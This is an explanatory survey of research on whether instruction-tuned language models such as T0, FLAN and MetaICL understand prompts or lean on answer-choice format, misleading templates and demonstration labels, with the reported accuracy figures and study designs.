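# Answer-choice format as a shallow cue in meta-trained language models

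## Meta-training, answer choices and the claim at issue

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It learns by predicting missing or following words across a very large body of writing, and a model with no further training is called a base model. Since about 2021, researchers have also used meta-training, which trains a base model further on many tasks at once, such as summarising an article or judging the mood of a review, so that it can also do tasks it was not trained on. In instruction tuning, the best-known kind of meta-training, each task comes with a written instruction. Instruction-tuned models did far better on unfamiliar tasks than their base models, and many researchers took this as a sign that the models had learned to understand instructions.

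The prompt, meaning the whole text that a model receives, usually contains an instruction and often shows the possible answers as well. The answer-choice format is the wording of those answers, their labels, and whether the prompt lists them. A model that had mainly learned to handle questions ending in "yes or no" might score well on a new task of that form with only a slight grasp of the task. Several groups of researchers have tried to find out how much of the gain from meta-training arose this way.

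### Training and testing T0

The early experiments centre on T0, a model that Sanh, Webson and colleagues built within the open research project BigScience and described in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They started from T5+LM, a base model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and collected existing datasets for language tasks. Each row of these datasets holds some text and a numerical label for the right answer. To turn rows into prompts, 36 contributors wrote templates, which are fixed texts with gaps for the contents of a row. An input template produces the question, a target template produces the answer, and a list called "Choices" holds the permitted answers. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should understand the resulting prompt. The collection grew to 2,073 templates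 for 177 datasets.

Sanh and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into twelve types of task. They trained T0 on eight types and held out four: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI), working out what a pronoun refers to, telling apart the senses of a word, and picking the best continuation of a text. They considered NLI a fair test because most people find it easy without having been taught it. They tested T0 zero-shot, with no training examples of the held-out tasks and no worked examples in the prompt. They reported results across all templates instead of picking the one that worked best.

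On RTE, an NLI dataset with two possible answers, T5+LM averaged 53.03 percent over ten templates, about what guessing would give, while T0 averaged 80.83. On CB, a small NLI dataset with three possible answers, the average rose from 34.34 to 70.12. T0 also equalled or beat GPT-3, an OpenAI base model about sixteen times its size, on nine of eleven held-out datasets. Single figures deserve some caution, though, because the choice of training data alone can evidently move a score on RTE by more than ten points. T0+, which had the same training as T0 plus several more datasets, averaged only 67.47 on RTE, while T0++, with still more datasets, reached 85.31.

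At about the same time, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, applied the method to a model of 137 billion parameters and called the result FLAN. They expected that a model trained on tasks described in words "will learn to follow instructions", including instructions for tasks it had never seen. If the model can do NLI without having seen examples of it, the instruction seems the obvious source of what to do. Webson and Pavlick (2021), who later tested this idea in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, explained its appeal by comparison with a person. Someone who sees two sentences and must reply 0 or 1 for a reward will need many tries to discover what earns it, but can start at once if asked in plain words whether one sentence follows from the other. Sanh and colleagues called understanding "the leading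 hypothesis" for the success of prompts, but stayed agnostic about it.

The design used by Sanh and colleagues leaves room for doubt. They found no clean way to sort tasks by skill, so they leaned towards sorting them by format. T0 was not trained on NLI, but it was trained on three datasets of paraphrase identification, many of whose templates present two sentences and ask for a yes or a no. Wei and colleagues dropped paraphrase data when they tested FLAN on NLI. Sanh and colleagues kept it, arguing that a paraphrase has to hold in both directions and an entailment in only one, that hardly any entailed pairs in RTE are also paraphrases, and that earlier work had found that training on paraphrases first made a model worse at RTE. These are good reasons to think that the two tasks differ in content, but their prompts still look alike.

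### One test item and its parts

One item in RTE has the premise "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." and the hypothesis "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." The hypothesis does not follow from the premise. One of the ten templates puts "Suppose" before the premise and "Can we infer that" before the hypothesis, and ends with "Yes or no?"

Five things are now in the prompt or behind it. The instruction is the wording that conveys the task, here the supposing and inferring. The input is the pair of headlines. The label space is the set of permitted answers, which has two members. The answer words are the strings that stand for them, "yes" for "follows" and "no" for "does not follow". The layout is the order of the pieces, the line breaks and the place of the answer list, if there is one. A researcher can alter the answer words and leave the task as it was:

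| Format | Text of the question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Suppose [premise] Can we infer that "[hypothesis]"? Yes or no? | no |
| Agree/disagree | Suppose [premise] We can then infer that "[hypothesis]". Agree or disagree? | disagree |
| A/B | Suppose [premise] Can we infer that "[hypothesis]"? A: it follows. B: it does not follow. | B |

A person who can answer one version can answer them all, but the versions may differ a good deal for a model. "Disagree" appears in training text mostly in arguments about opinions, and "B" has no meaning until the model matches it to the option beside it in the list. The table also shows a practical problem, which is that changing the answer words tends to change the instruction slightly, because the agree/disagree version needs a statement where the yes/no version has a question.

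Developers of language models recognized early that the choice of answer words matters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 meaningful answer words, such as "True" and "False", in place of labels such as 0 and 1. When Sanh and colleagues later ran GPT-3 on RTE with their ten templates, nine gave results close to chance, with a median of 52.96 percent. The tenth, copied from Brown and colleagues, gave 58.8 percent. It is the only one of the ten that uses "True" and "False" as answer words, but it is also the tersest, with the bare word "Question" where the others spell out the inference. The comparison therefore does not show which difference helped, and separating the two requires an experiment that varies one at a time.

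### Rank classification

Sanh and colleagues scored T0 on such tasks by rank classification, as Brown and colleagues had done for GPT-3. This method compares the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers, instead of reading what the model writes. Let x be the prompt and L the set of permitted answers. For each answer ℓ in L, the tester computes P(ℓ | x), the probability that the model gives to ℓ as the next piece of text. If ℓ consists of several tokens (words or parts of words), this is the product of the probabilities of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The answer with the highest probability counts as the model's prediction.

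For the headlines, suppose a base model gives "no" a probability of 0.02 and "yes" 0.01, and spreads the other 0.97 over text that continues a newspaper story. Rank classification records "no" and marks the item correct, but the same model would almost never produce a permitted answer when generating freely.

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) measured the total probability that models assign to the answers in L, which this scoring ignores. This sum of P(ℓ | x) is 0.03 in the invented case. On MMLU, a collection of four-way exam questions, it averaged 0 percent when the models saw neither question nor options. Showing the options without the question raised it to 67 percent, while accuracy stayed near the 25 percent expected from guessing. Adding the question then raised the sum by only 3 points and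 accuracy by about 12. So the models mostly learned from the options which strings count as answers, and the question helped them find the right one. Rank classification accuracy shows only the second effect.

The ranking can also mislead. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a model may divide its probability among many ways of saying "yes", so the exact string "yes" can receive less probability than the idea it expresses. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, drew the general distinction between giving probability to a string and selecting the concept it stands for. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed that synonyms outside L cannot change the winner if the total probability outside L is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. With 0.55 on the leading answer, 0.35 on its rival and 0.10 elsewhere, the rival could reach 0.45 at most. The invented headline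 case fails this test, with 0.97 elsewhere and a gap of 0.01. FLAN addressed the problem by adding the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers to each classification prompt, which made the answer-choice format explicit during training.

Because rank classification restricts the base model to "yes" and "no" too, T0 cannot have improved from 53 to 81 percent on RTE just by learning to use only those two words. Its training must have changed which word ranked higher. This does not prove that T0 used the instruction. A base model that prefers "yes" for every input scores near chance, and training on other yes/no questions about sentence pairs could have taught T0 to choose between the words by comparing the sentences in some way, regardless of the instruction.

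### Shortcuts, and three claims of different strength

A shortcut is a feature of a test that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Many shortcuts are in the data itself. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) trained the model RoBERTa with prompts on a test of everyday cause and effect. It solved more than 80 percent of the items that contained word patterns associated with the right answer, but only 54 to 58 percent of the rest, where guessing yields 50. The answer-choice format works less directly. The words "yes or no" do not themselves favour "no" for the headlines, but they can lead the model to answer as it learned to in training tasks that looked the same. Those answers may be right often enough to be mistaken for an understanding of the new task.

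People who say that instruction-tuned models "just use the format" may mean any of three things, and the evidence needed differs for each.

The weak claim is that accuracy depends on the answer format. A single experiment can establish it by keeping the items and the instruction fixed, changing only the form of the answer, and showing that accuracy moves more than it does between ordinary rewordings. Similar scores across a wide range of formats would count against it. Current evidence strongly supports the claim. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked a base model for the same answers in four forms, including a bare answer and a field in the data notation JSON. Accuracy shifted by up to 70 points on a set of school science questions and by 22.5 points on average over six tasks. The best format also varies between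 models. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that two base models did best when the prompt contained no options, whereas the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 needed them. But the weak claim implies little about understanding, because a model might understand a question perfectly and still make mistakes with the JSON.

The middle claim is that the format matters more than the meaning of the task. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2022) made a claim of this kind in *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model*, the source of the phrase "answer choice format". Testing it requires varying both format and meaning in one experiment. The claim would gain support if practice on an unrelated task with matching answers helped more than practice on a related task with different answers, or if new answer words did more damage than a false instruction. The opposite results would count against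 it. Webson and Pavlick's test for meaning is that an annotator who understands a sound instruction should do better with it than with a misleading instruction, irrelevant text or no instruction. The middle claim's weakness is that format and meaning have no common unit. Swapping "yes" for "true" is a small change and swapping "yes" for "no" is a large one, so the verdict depends on which changes the experimenters compare.

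The strong claim is that the gains from meta-training come entirely from learning the format. If so, training that teaches the formats but not the meaning of the instructions should give the full benefit, and the benefit should disappear when the answers take an unfamiliar form. Because the claim covers all of the gains, a single reliable gain that remains when the format is held constant is enough to refute it.

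An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows that the text around the input matters, but it falls short of such a refutation because it doesn't show which part of that text matters. They retrained their model once with bare inputs and outputs and once with only the name of the task and dataset in front of each input. Both versions did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. The version with bare inputs is weak evidence because it was tested with instructions but trained without them. The version with names is better evidence because Wei and colleagues tested it with names as well as with instructions. But a full template differs from a name in layout and phrasing as well as meaning, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

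Two studies from 2026 lend the strong claim some support. Gan and colleagues found that training could raise accuracy by more than 40 points in the format used for training and hardly at all in others. Some skills were less tied to the training format, and correcting a limit on output length turned an apparent gain in school mathematics into a large loss, which shows how easily the test setup can produce such effects. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, rewrote multiple-choice questions as plain statements, one per option, and checked which statement each of 95 models assigned the highest probability. Instruction tuning barely changed these rankings, although when models were simply asked the question, the answers of instruction-tuned models became more accurate than the rankings at smaller sizes than those of base models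 did. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its probabilities into a selected answer. However, the models' top two statements were very close in probability, so the statement test may miss a real gain in knowledge. Selecting an answer on request also involves both following the instruction and handling the format, which a test of the strong claim has to separate.

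## Misleading instructions and changed answer words in T0 and GPT-3

Webson and Pavlick changed one part of the prompt at a time to test whether models such as T0 use the instruction or just treat the prompt as another yes/no question. First they kept "yes" and "no" as the answer words and replaced the instruction with a wrong or pointless one. Then they kept the instruction and changed the answer words. They combined more than 30 templates with 13 sets of answer words to make over 390 prompts.

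### Five kinds of template

The templates differ in what they would tell a person to do:

| Category | Example | What a literal reader would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | [premise] Are we justified in saying that "[hypothesis]"? | Whether the hypothesis follows |
| Moderately misleading | [premise] Can that be paraphrased as: "[hypothesis]"? | Whether both texts mean the same |
| Extremely misleading | [premise] Is this a sports news? [hypothesis] | The topic of the text |
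| Irrelevant | [premise] Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "[hypothesis]"? | Nothing definite |
| Null | [premise] [hypothesis] | Nothing definite |

The moderately misleading templates pose a task close to NLI, but a model that followed them faithfully would give wrong answers. In a sample of 30 RTE pairs, one of the two researchers counted 17 entailments and only one paraphrase. A model that took the paraphrase question literally would say "no" to 29 pairs and match the RTE labels on about 14. Webson and Pavlick wrote all the templates before testing them, so they could not pick only those that supported their case.

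The experiments tested the prompts with no labelled examples and with 4 to 256 of them. ALBERT (235 million parameters), T5+LM and T0 were trained further on the examples, which changes the model itself. GPT-3's prompt instead contained 16 examples, the most that would fit. The models with 11 billion parameters were tested only with 0 and 16 examples. GPT-3 was run once and the other models four times, each time with a different draw of examples.

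### Results by model

The table gives median accuracy on RTE in percent, where guessing yields about 50.

| Model | Examples | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion | 0 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 |
| T0, 11 billion | 0 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 0 | 82.3 | 73.3 | 65.0 | 50.9 |
| ALBERT | 16 | 67.0 | 60.8 | 63.9 | 67.9 |
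| T5+LM, 11 billion | 16 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 64.3 |
| T0, 11 billion | 16 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 79.1 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 16 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-3 | 16 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 |

Only the instruction-tuned models did much better than chance without examples, so the direct evidence on zero-shot use is in the first three rows. The smallest T0 had almost the same median with good and with misleading instructions. The version with 11 billion parameters did clearly worse with irrelevant and extremely misleading templates, but its loss on the moderately misleading ones was too small to be statistically reliable. T0++, which is the same size but was trained on more datasets, was the only model that did reliably better with instructive templates than with every other category. Its median fell by 31 points when an irrelevant remark replaced the instruction. Sensitivity to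 the instruction thus grew with size and with the amount of instruction tuning, which weakens the strong claim that such tuning teaches only formats.

Sixteen examples removed most of these differences. With irrelevant templates, T0++ rose from 50.9 to 82.7 percent, half a point below its result with instructive templates. No model that had seen examples did reliably worse with irrelevant templates than with instructive ones. Neither kind of misleading template was consistently more harmful, since ALBERT did worse with the moderate kind and T0 with the extreme kind. T5+LM lost about seven points on both, but T0 of the same size lost nothing on the moderate kind, which is why Webson and Pavlick called T0 "somewhat too robust". Null templates came last for every model in the lower five rows, so even an irrelevant sentence between premise and hypothesis was better than none.

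Webson and Pavlick base their argument on how small the differences are, because a nonsignificant result does not prove that two conditions are equal. This argument works well for T0 but less well for GPT-3, whose instructive and irrelevant medians differ by four points. That gap is more than a quarter of GPT-3's margin over chance, and a single run with a handful of templates could easily miss a real effect of that size.

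### The grammar question

In the best-known result, T0++ scored 78 percent with no examples when the text between the two sentences was a question about whether the passage was grammatically correct. It scored almost the same with the proper instruction, "Are we justified in saying that". Experts wrote the RTE texts and all of them are grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar instruction would always answer "yes" and score 52.7 percent, the share of test items for which "yes" is correct. T0++ can only have gained the other 25 points by comparing the two sentences, which it was not instructed to do.

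This comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, though, because the grammar question was the best of the five extremely misleading templates for T0++, and "Are we justified in saying that" was the worst of the ten instructive ones. The average score was 63.5 percent for the extremely misleading templates and 82.4 percent for the instructive ones. Another misleading template asked "Is this French?" A model that followed this instruction would always answer "no" and score 47.3 percent. T0++ scored 48.4 percent, which suggests that it followed the instruction, although random answers would score about the same. Webson and Pavlick offer the grammar result as an existence proof, and it does show that a model can score high on NLI without being instructed to do NLI, but this one template cannot establish how often T0++ disregards its instructions.

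### Changed answer words

The 13 sets of answer words fall into four groups. The first contains only the pair "yes" and "no". Six pairs mean roughly the same as "yes" and "no", such as "true" and "false" or "agree" and "disagree". Three are arbitrary, such as "cat" for "follows" and "dog" for "does not follow". The last three are reversed, so that "no" stands for "follows".

Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median by 22.2 points with its best instructive template and 32 examples. With the same number of examples, the medians of its best and worst template categories differed by less than ten points. A drop of this kind is partly a good sign, because a model that knows what "no" means should be slow to use it for "yes". But models also learned far more slowly with near-synonyms such as "agree" and "disagree", and needed 256 examples to catch up. This is harder to excuse, because a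 person could switch to these words with almost no effort. GPT-3 was sensitive even to capital letters. For the same item, it often gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" but "Yes" a lower probability than "No".

Webson and Pavlick then compared the two kinds of change directly. They trained the smaller T0 with the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" and the answers "yes" and "no", and separately with an appropriate question, whether the hypothesis is true given the passage, and the answers "cat" and "dog". The model performed much better with the misleading question and familiar answers. With many arbitrary answer pairs, models struggled to reach a median accuracy of 60 percent after 64 examples. In an earlier psychological experiment, adults reached that level in 18 trials when they had to link larger and smaller quantities to a star and a diamond without verbal instructions.

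This result is the study's strongest support for the middle claim, that the format matters more than the meaning of the task. But the comparison is unfair, because the correct instruction doesn't define "cat" as "it follows". A person would be baffled too without examples. The experiment measures how quickly a model learns an unexplained code. The near-synonyms are a fairer test because they need no explanation.

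In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) used the instruction to tell models which word to use for each class on nine binary classification datasets, including RTE, and gave no examples. Small models did worse with neutral words such as "lake" and "river" than with natural ones. The gap almost vanished for the strongest OpenAI models of the time, including GPT-4, so arbitrary words caused capable models little trouble once the instruction explained them.

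Swapping the class names themselves was another matter. Told to write "negative" for a positive text and "contradiction" for an entailment, ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged about what guessing would give. The average conceals a split between tasks. GPT-4 lost only 5 points on film reviews but 99 on SICK, an NLI dataset. With two possible answers, a loss of 99 points means that GPT-4 judged nearly every pair correctly and then wrote the usual word instead of the swapped one. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning first, the NLI results improved a lot, but over all nine datasets GPT-4 still fell 24.3 points short of its accuracy with natural words. (Other researchers have tried to train this sensitivity to answer words away.)

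### Listing the answers in the prompt

A prompt can also name its answer words. Webson and Pavlick added hints such as "True or false?" to their templates to help the models, but accuracy often dropped. In *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, however, Orlanski (2022) found that prompts listing the answers tended to do better. He adapted 95 prompts, written for about twenty tasks, so that each worked with any of eight datasets. He then ran them all on the 3-billion-parameter T0 and ranked them by accuracy within each dataset, with rank 1 as the best. Prompts that listed the answers had a median rank of 33.12, compared with 52.25 for the rest. Those that labeled the options with letters, as in "A) yes B) no", had a median rank of 22.25.

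The task a prompt was written for hardly seemed to matter. On RTE, median accuracy was 73.3 percent with prompts written for mathematical word problems, 61.4 percent with prompts written for RTE, and 59.6 percent with no prompt. Prompts designed for the dataset being tested did best in only one of the eight cases. Like the grammar question, this suggests that much of T0's accuracy comes from something other than a correct description of the task. The answer-choice format is a natural candidate, since prompts for word problems often include lettered options.

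The evidence that listing the answers helps is weaker than the medians suggest. Orlanski compared existing prompts, not pairs that differed only in whether they listed the answers, so the prompts with answers may have been better for other reasons. The ranks of those prompts also varied widely, with the middle half running from about 20 to 59. The correlation between listing the answers and rank was only -0.14, where a negative value means a better rank. The prompts from a bargaining dataset, which include lettered ones, tied for the worst median rank of any task.

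The two studies probably conflict less than they seem to. Orlanski tested models zero-shot, where a list of choices is the only sign of which answers are allowed. Webson and Pavlick reported that hints hurt models trained on labelled examples, which already show the allowed answers. Their hint also introduced "true" and "false", which the models handled worse than "yes" and "no". Their zero-shot results are closer to Orlanski's. Two of the ten instructive templates contain "Yes or no?", and these ranked first and second for the same small T0 that Orlanski used.

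### From equal scores to a lack of understanding

Webson and Pavlick expected anyone who understands instructions to do best with good templates, but most of the models did about as well with some of the bad ones. They concluded that these models do not use instructions the way people do. They considered a difference in scores between good and bad templates necessary for understanding, but not proof of it. Because they measured only accuracy on NLI, they had to address two other explanations for equal scores.

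A lack of competence could also explain why an instruction's wording makes no difference. A model might understand the instruction perfectly and still be unable to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This is a serious worry for base models given no examples, since they score near chance whatever the prompt. Webson and Pavlick therefore relied mostly on models that had seen examples and did the task well. They also tested ALBERT models trained on RTE using HANS, a dataset built to expose reliance on cues such as shared words, and the models did reasonably well.

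Moving to labelled examples solves that problem and creates another. After 32 sentence pairs with their answers, the examples show what the task is, and an instruction has little left to add. A learner who had understood the paraphrase question would see that it did not fit the answers and would have good reason to drop it. Equal scores at this stage are weak evidence that the learner never understood the question. (Webson and Pavlick mention related work in which examples in the prompt helped even with wrong labels.)

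The other explanation is a lack of compliance, meaning that the model might understand the instruction but disregard it. Webson and Pavlick answer that a model that ignored its templates would show no consistent differences between the categories, whereas null templates and some misleading ones did consistently worse. This rules out the model ignoring templates entirely, but it could still be responding to their layout rather than their meaning, as one of the paper's checks suggests. When Webson and Pavlick removed the quotation marks and the question mark from the irrelevant templates, ALBERT and T0 did substantially worse, but removing them from the instructive templates made no significant difference. The punctuation may have made a remark about zoning look like a question about the hypothesis. However, T5+LM showed no such effect, so punctuation cannot be the full explanation.

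Better evidence requires items on which following the instruction and doing NLI give different answers. It also requires human participants, because the argument starts from a prediction about human behaviour that Webson and Pavlick had not tested.

### The same instructions given to people

Two years later, they and two colleagues supplied both. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, built 194 items from 22 of the earlier templates, lightly edited. For the misleading templates, they picked sentence pairs by hand so that following the instruction and doing NLI always give opposite answers. One passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The question is whether the passage and the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck" have many similar words. Someone who follows the instruction says "yes", and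 someone who does NLI says "no".

They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person one test item followed by four control items. They discarded 93 of the 597 responses because they were submitted too quickly to be careful, which left 504. The models were T0++, Flan-T5 (an instruction-tuned model that, unlike T0++, was trained on NLI), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

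People still did NLI when the instructions were irrelevant. When the text between the sentences was a complaint about inflections in English, people scored 79 percent on NLI, T0++ and Flan-T5 scored 83, GPT-4 scored 75 and GPT-3.5 scored 67. This removes half of the 2021 argument, since people who understand English also do well with irrelevant instructions. It also reverses the interpretation of one earlier finding, because Webson and Pavlick had counted the collapse of T0++'s zero-shot accuracy under irrelevant templates in its favour, and people show no such collapse.

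The results supported the other half of the argument. When asked to do a task other than NLI, people mostly did that task and so scored low on NLI. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do NLI anyway. When asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, people scored 0 percent on NLI and T0++ scored 100 percent, answering every item as if the question had been about inference. Inability does not explain people's low scores, because participants who got both control items on the other tasks right scored even lower on NLI under misleading instructions.

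GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, but unevenly. On the same-meaning question it scored 100 percent on NLI, as T0++ did. Each misleading instruction had only five items, so one answer moves a model's score by 20 points, and the models' ranking on any single template means little. NLI may also be an unusually natural task to perform when given two sentences and no clear request, as Webson and colleagues acknowledge. People might fall back less readily on some other task.

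In a small pilot relevant to the results with labelled examples, one student answered the paraphrase question 32 times and was told each time whether the answer was right by the standards of NLI. The student soon gave up the literal reading and worked out that the second sentence only had to follow from the first. With the grammar question, one student found the hidden task and another stayed confused. Eight students took part in this version, too few for firm conclusions. Still, people evidently can abandon a misleading instruction when feedback contradicts it, so the 2021 study's zero-shot results are more telling than its results with labelled examples.

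### Conflicting instructions in models of 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments keep the idea of setting an instruction against a habit, though they use other tasks. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked five sizes of the model Qwen3.5 first to do a task normally and then to depart from it, by choosing a wrong option, reporting the opposite sentiment or doubling the result of a sum. Let y be the ordinary right answer, s the model's answer to the standard instruction and c its answer to the conflicting one. The failure rate is P(c = y | s = y), the share of items solved under the standard instruction on which the model gives the ordinary answer again when told not to. Counting only solved items removes most of the worry about competence. The table shows the rate in percent for a reading test with four options, a set of film reviews and a set of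 arithmetic problems:

| Parameters | Reading (RACE-M) | Film reviews | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest model answered 70 percent of the reading questions correctly but almost never avoided the right option when told to, a failure that an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed. The largest model nearly always complied on reading questions, but less often in arithmetic. For mid-sized models, compliance depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. The 49.9 percent rate for film reviews is an average over three wordings that produced very different results.

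These figures count against the strong claim more directly than anything in the 2021 study. The question, options and answer letters were the same under both instructions, and only the opening line changed. The answer-choice format therefore cannot explain why the largest model switches from the right option to a wrong one. Farajidizaji and Raina tested only one family of models, with reasoning mode switched off.

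Reasoning before the answer affects models differently. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) describes a translation test in which the prompt supplies a meaning for a word and one of five framings tells the model to ignore it. GPT-5.5 used the forbidden meaning in 29 percent of such cases without reasoning and in none with it. Reasoning had the opposite effect on two Qwen3 models, which used the supplied meaning in about 99 percent of all trials with reasoning on. They must therefore have used it in more than nine out of ten cases where the prompt told them not to. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, similarly found that reasoning models often override clearly stated conditions in altered mathematics problems and puzzles and solve the familiar version instead.

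In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that the wording of a prompt measurably shifts the labels a model chooses on NLI. This does not show that the model followed the prompt, because irrelevant text can also have effects. *Spurious Prompts* (2026), which tested irrelevant prompts on mathematical and medical questions among others, reports that removing individual parts of such a prompt lowered accuracy.

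The evidence on the newest systems comes from longer tasks. *MultiVerse* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on jobs with added rules of conduct. GPT-6 Astra broke rules about when to ask for clarification in only 1.1 percent of cases. Across all models, rules about the content and format of the reply were among the most often broken. These rates are a poor measure of everyday reliability, because annotators kept adding rules to some of the tasks until a reference model failed.

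## Random labels in the examples given to a model

A prompt can also convey a task without any instruction, through demonstrations, which are example inputs paired with their answers. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model uses demonstrations to handle a new input with no change to its parameters. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the answers with random ones and found that most models did almost as well as before. If the models had been learning from the demonstrations which answers go with which inputs, as the term "in-context learning" suggests, random answers should have made them do much worse.

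### One prompt with correct and with random labels

Min and colleagues chose 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 with multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, each an input with a label, and normally no instruction. The table shows two demonstrations from a dataset of financial news, where the permitted labels are "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The last column belongs to a later experiment.

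| Input | Correct label | Random label | Random English word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulation revenue has increased by 5% in Finland … | positive | neutral | unanimity |
| Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | neutral | negative | wave |

The model has to label a new sentence that follows the last demonstration. In the random version, every permitted label is equally likely for every input, so about a third of the labels are still right in this dataset, and about half would be in a two-way task. But the sentence-label pairs no longer show that rising revenue counts as positive.

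Min and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and scored each in two ways, for twelve set-ups in total. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all of them, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. MetaICL, the only meta-trained model of the six, had the smallest loss, at 0.1 to 0.9 points.

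In some set-ups, labels that were all wrong did little more harm than random labels. MetaICL kept 92 percent of the benefit of correct demonstrations on classification and all of it on multiple-choice questions. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97 percent of the benefit on multiple-choice questions. It lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

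Some of this insensitivity means little because, under one of the two scoring methods, GPT-2, GPT-J and another base model did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so random labels could hardly lower their scores. Some drops were also much larger than the average, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points on the financial news dataset.

Min and colleagues attribute the main result to what the models learned before the test. A base model's training data includes many cheerful reviews near the word "positive", so the model may need the demonstrations only to identify which familiar task to perform. Sentences about company revenue followed by "positive" or "neutral" identify the task whether or not the labels are correct. Randomizing the labels therefore removes only one source of the task's meaning and leaves two others in the prompt, the inputs and the answer words.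 This limits the experiment's support for the middle claim, that format matters more than the meaning of the task.

### Direct and channel scoring

The first of the two scoring methods, direct scoring, is just rank classification with demonstrations in the prompt. If these are (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ) and x is the new input, it picks the label y with the highest

P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x).

Channel scoring turns every pair round, so that the label comes before the input, and picks the label with the highest

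P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y).

For the sentence about revenue, channel scoring puts "positive", "neutral" and "negative" in front in turn and compares how probable the sentence then becomes.

The second method is based on Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x). P(x) is the same for every label, so if all labels are also equally likely in advance, the label that makes the input most probable is the most probable label given the input. Both methods would then choose the same answer if the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent. Language models' probabilities are not perfectly consistent, so the two methods can disagree, and they depend on different parts of the demonstrations.

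### Four components of a demonstration

Min and colleagues distinguished four things that demonstrations provide: the mapping from inputs to labels, the kind of text the inputs contain, the label space, and the format that pairs each input with a label. They removed each in turn. For the last three, they used nine datasets and compared MetaICL with GPT-J.

| Component | How Min and colleagues removed it | Cost |
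|---|---|---|
| Input-label mapping | Random labels from the permitted set | 0 to 5 points |
| Input text | Sentences from an unrelated news collection | 3 to 16 points, but almost nothing for MetaICL with direct scoring |
| Label space | Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, 0 to 2 with channel scoring |
| Pairing format | Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Nearly all the benefit of demonstrations, or more |

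The random English words came from a list of about 61,000, and each task received as many words as it had classes. The words appeared only in the demonstrations, and the model still had to choose among the original labels for the new input. This explains why performance fell with direct scoring but not with channel scoring. Direct scoring requires the model to predict "positive" or "neutral" after sixteen examples that end in words such as "unanimity" and "wave", whereas in channel scoring the tester supplies the label and the model predicts only the input.

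By the same logic, channel scoring should depend more on the input text, and both models lost accuracy under channel scoring when unrelated sentences replaced the inputs. But GPT-J also lost accuracy under direct scoring, and on multiple-choice questions it scored lower than it did with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues suggest that familiar kinds of input make the task more like ordinary text prediction, which would help under either method.

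The pairing format matters most when combined with either the right labels or the right inputs. When Min and colleagues paired random news sentences with random labels from the right set, MetaICL with direct scoring kept 95 percent of the benefit of correct demonstrations on classification and 82 percent on multiple-choice questions. It did significantly worse when they removed the sentences and left only the labels. So for this model, a prompt with irrelevant inputs and random labels was almost as good as a correct one, as long as it showed the permitted answers in their usual place. Under channel scoring, both models kept 75 to 87 percent of the benefit when the right inputs were paired with random English words.

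### The effect of meta-training in MetaICL

MetaICL is a version of GPT-2 Large that Min and three colleagues trained further in 2021, using many datasets, to answer new inputs that follow a series of demonstrations. None of the 26 test datasets was in its training data.

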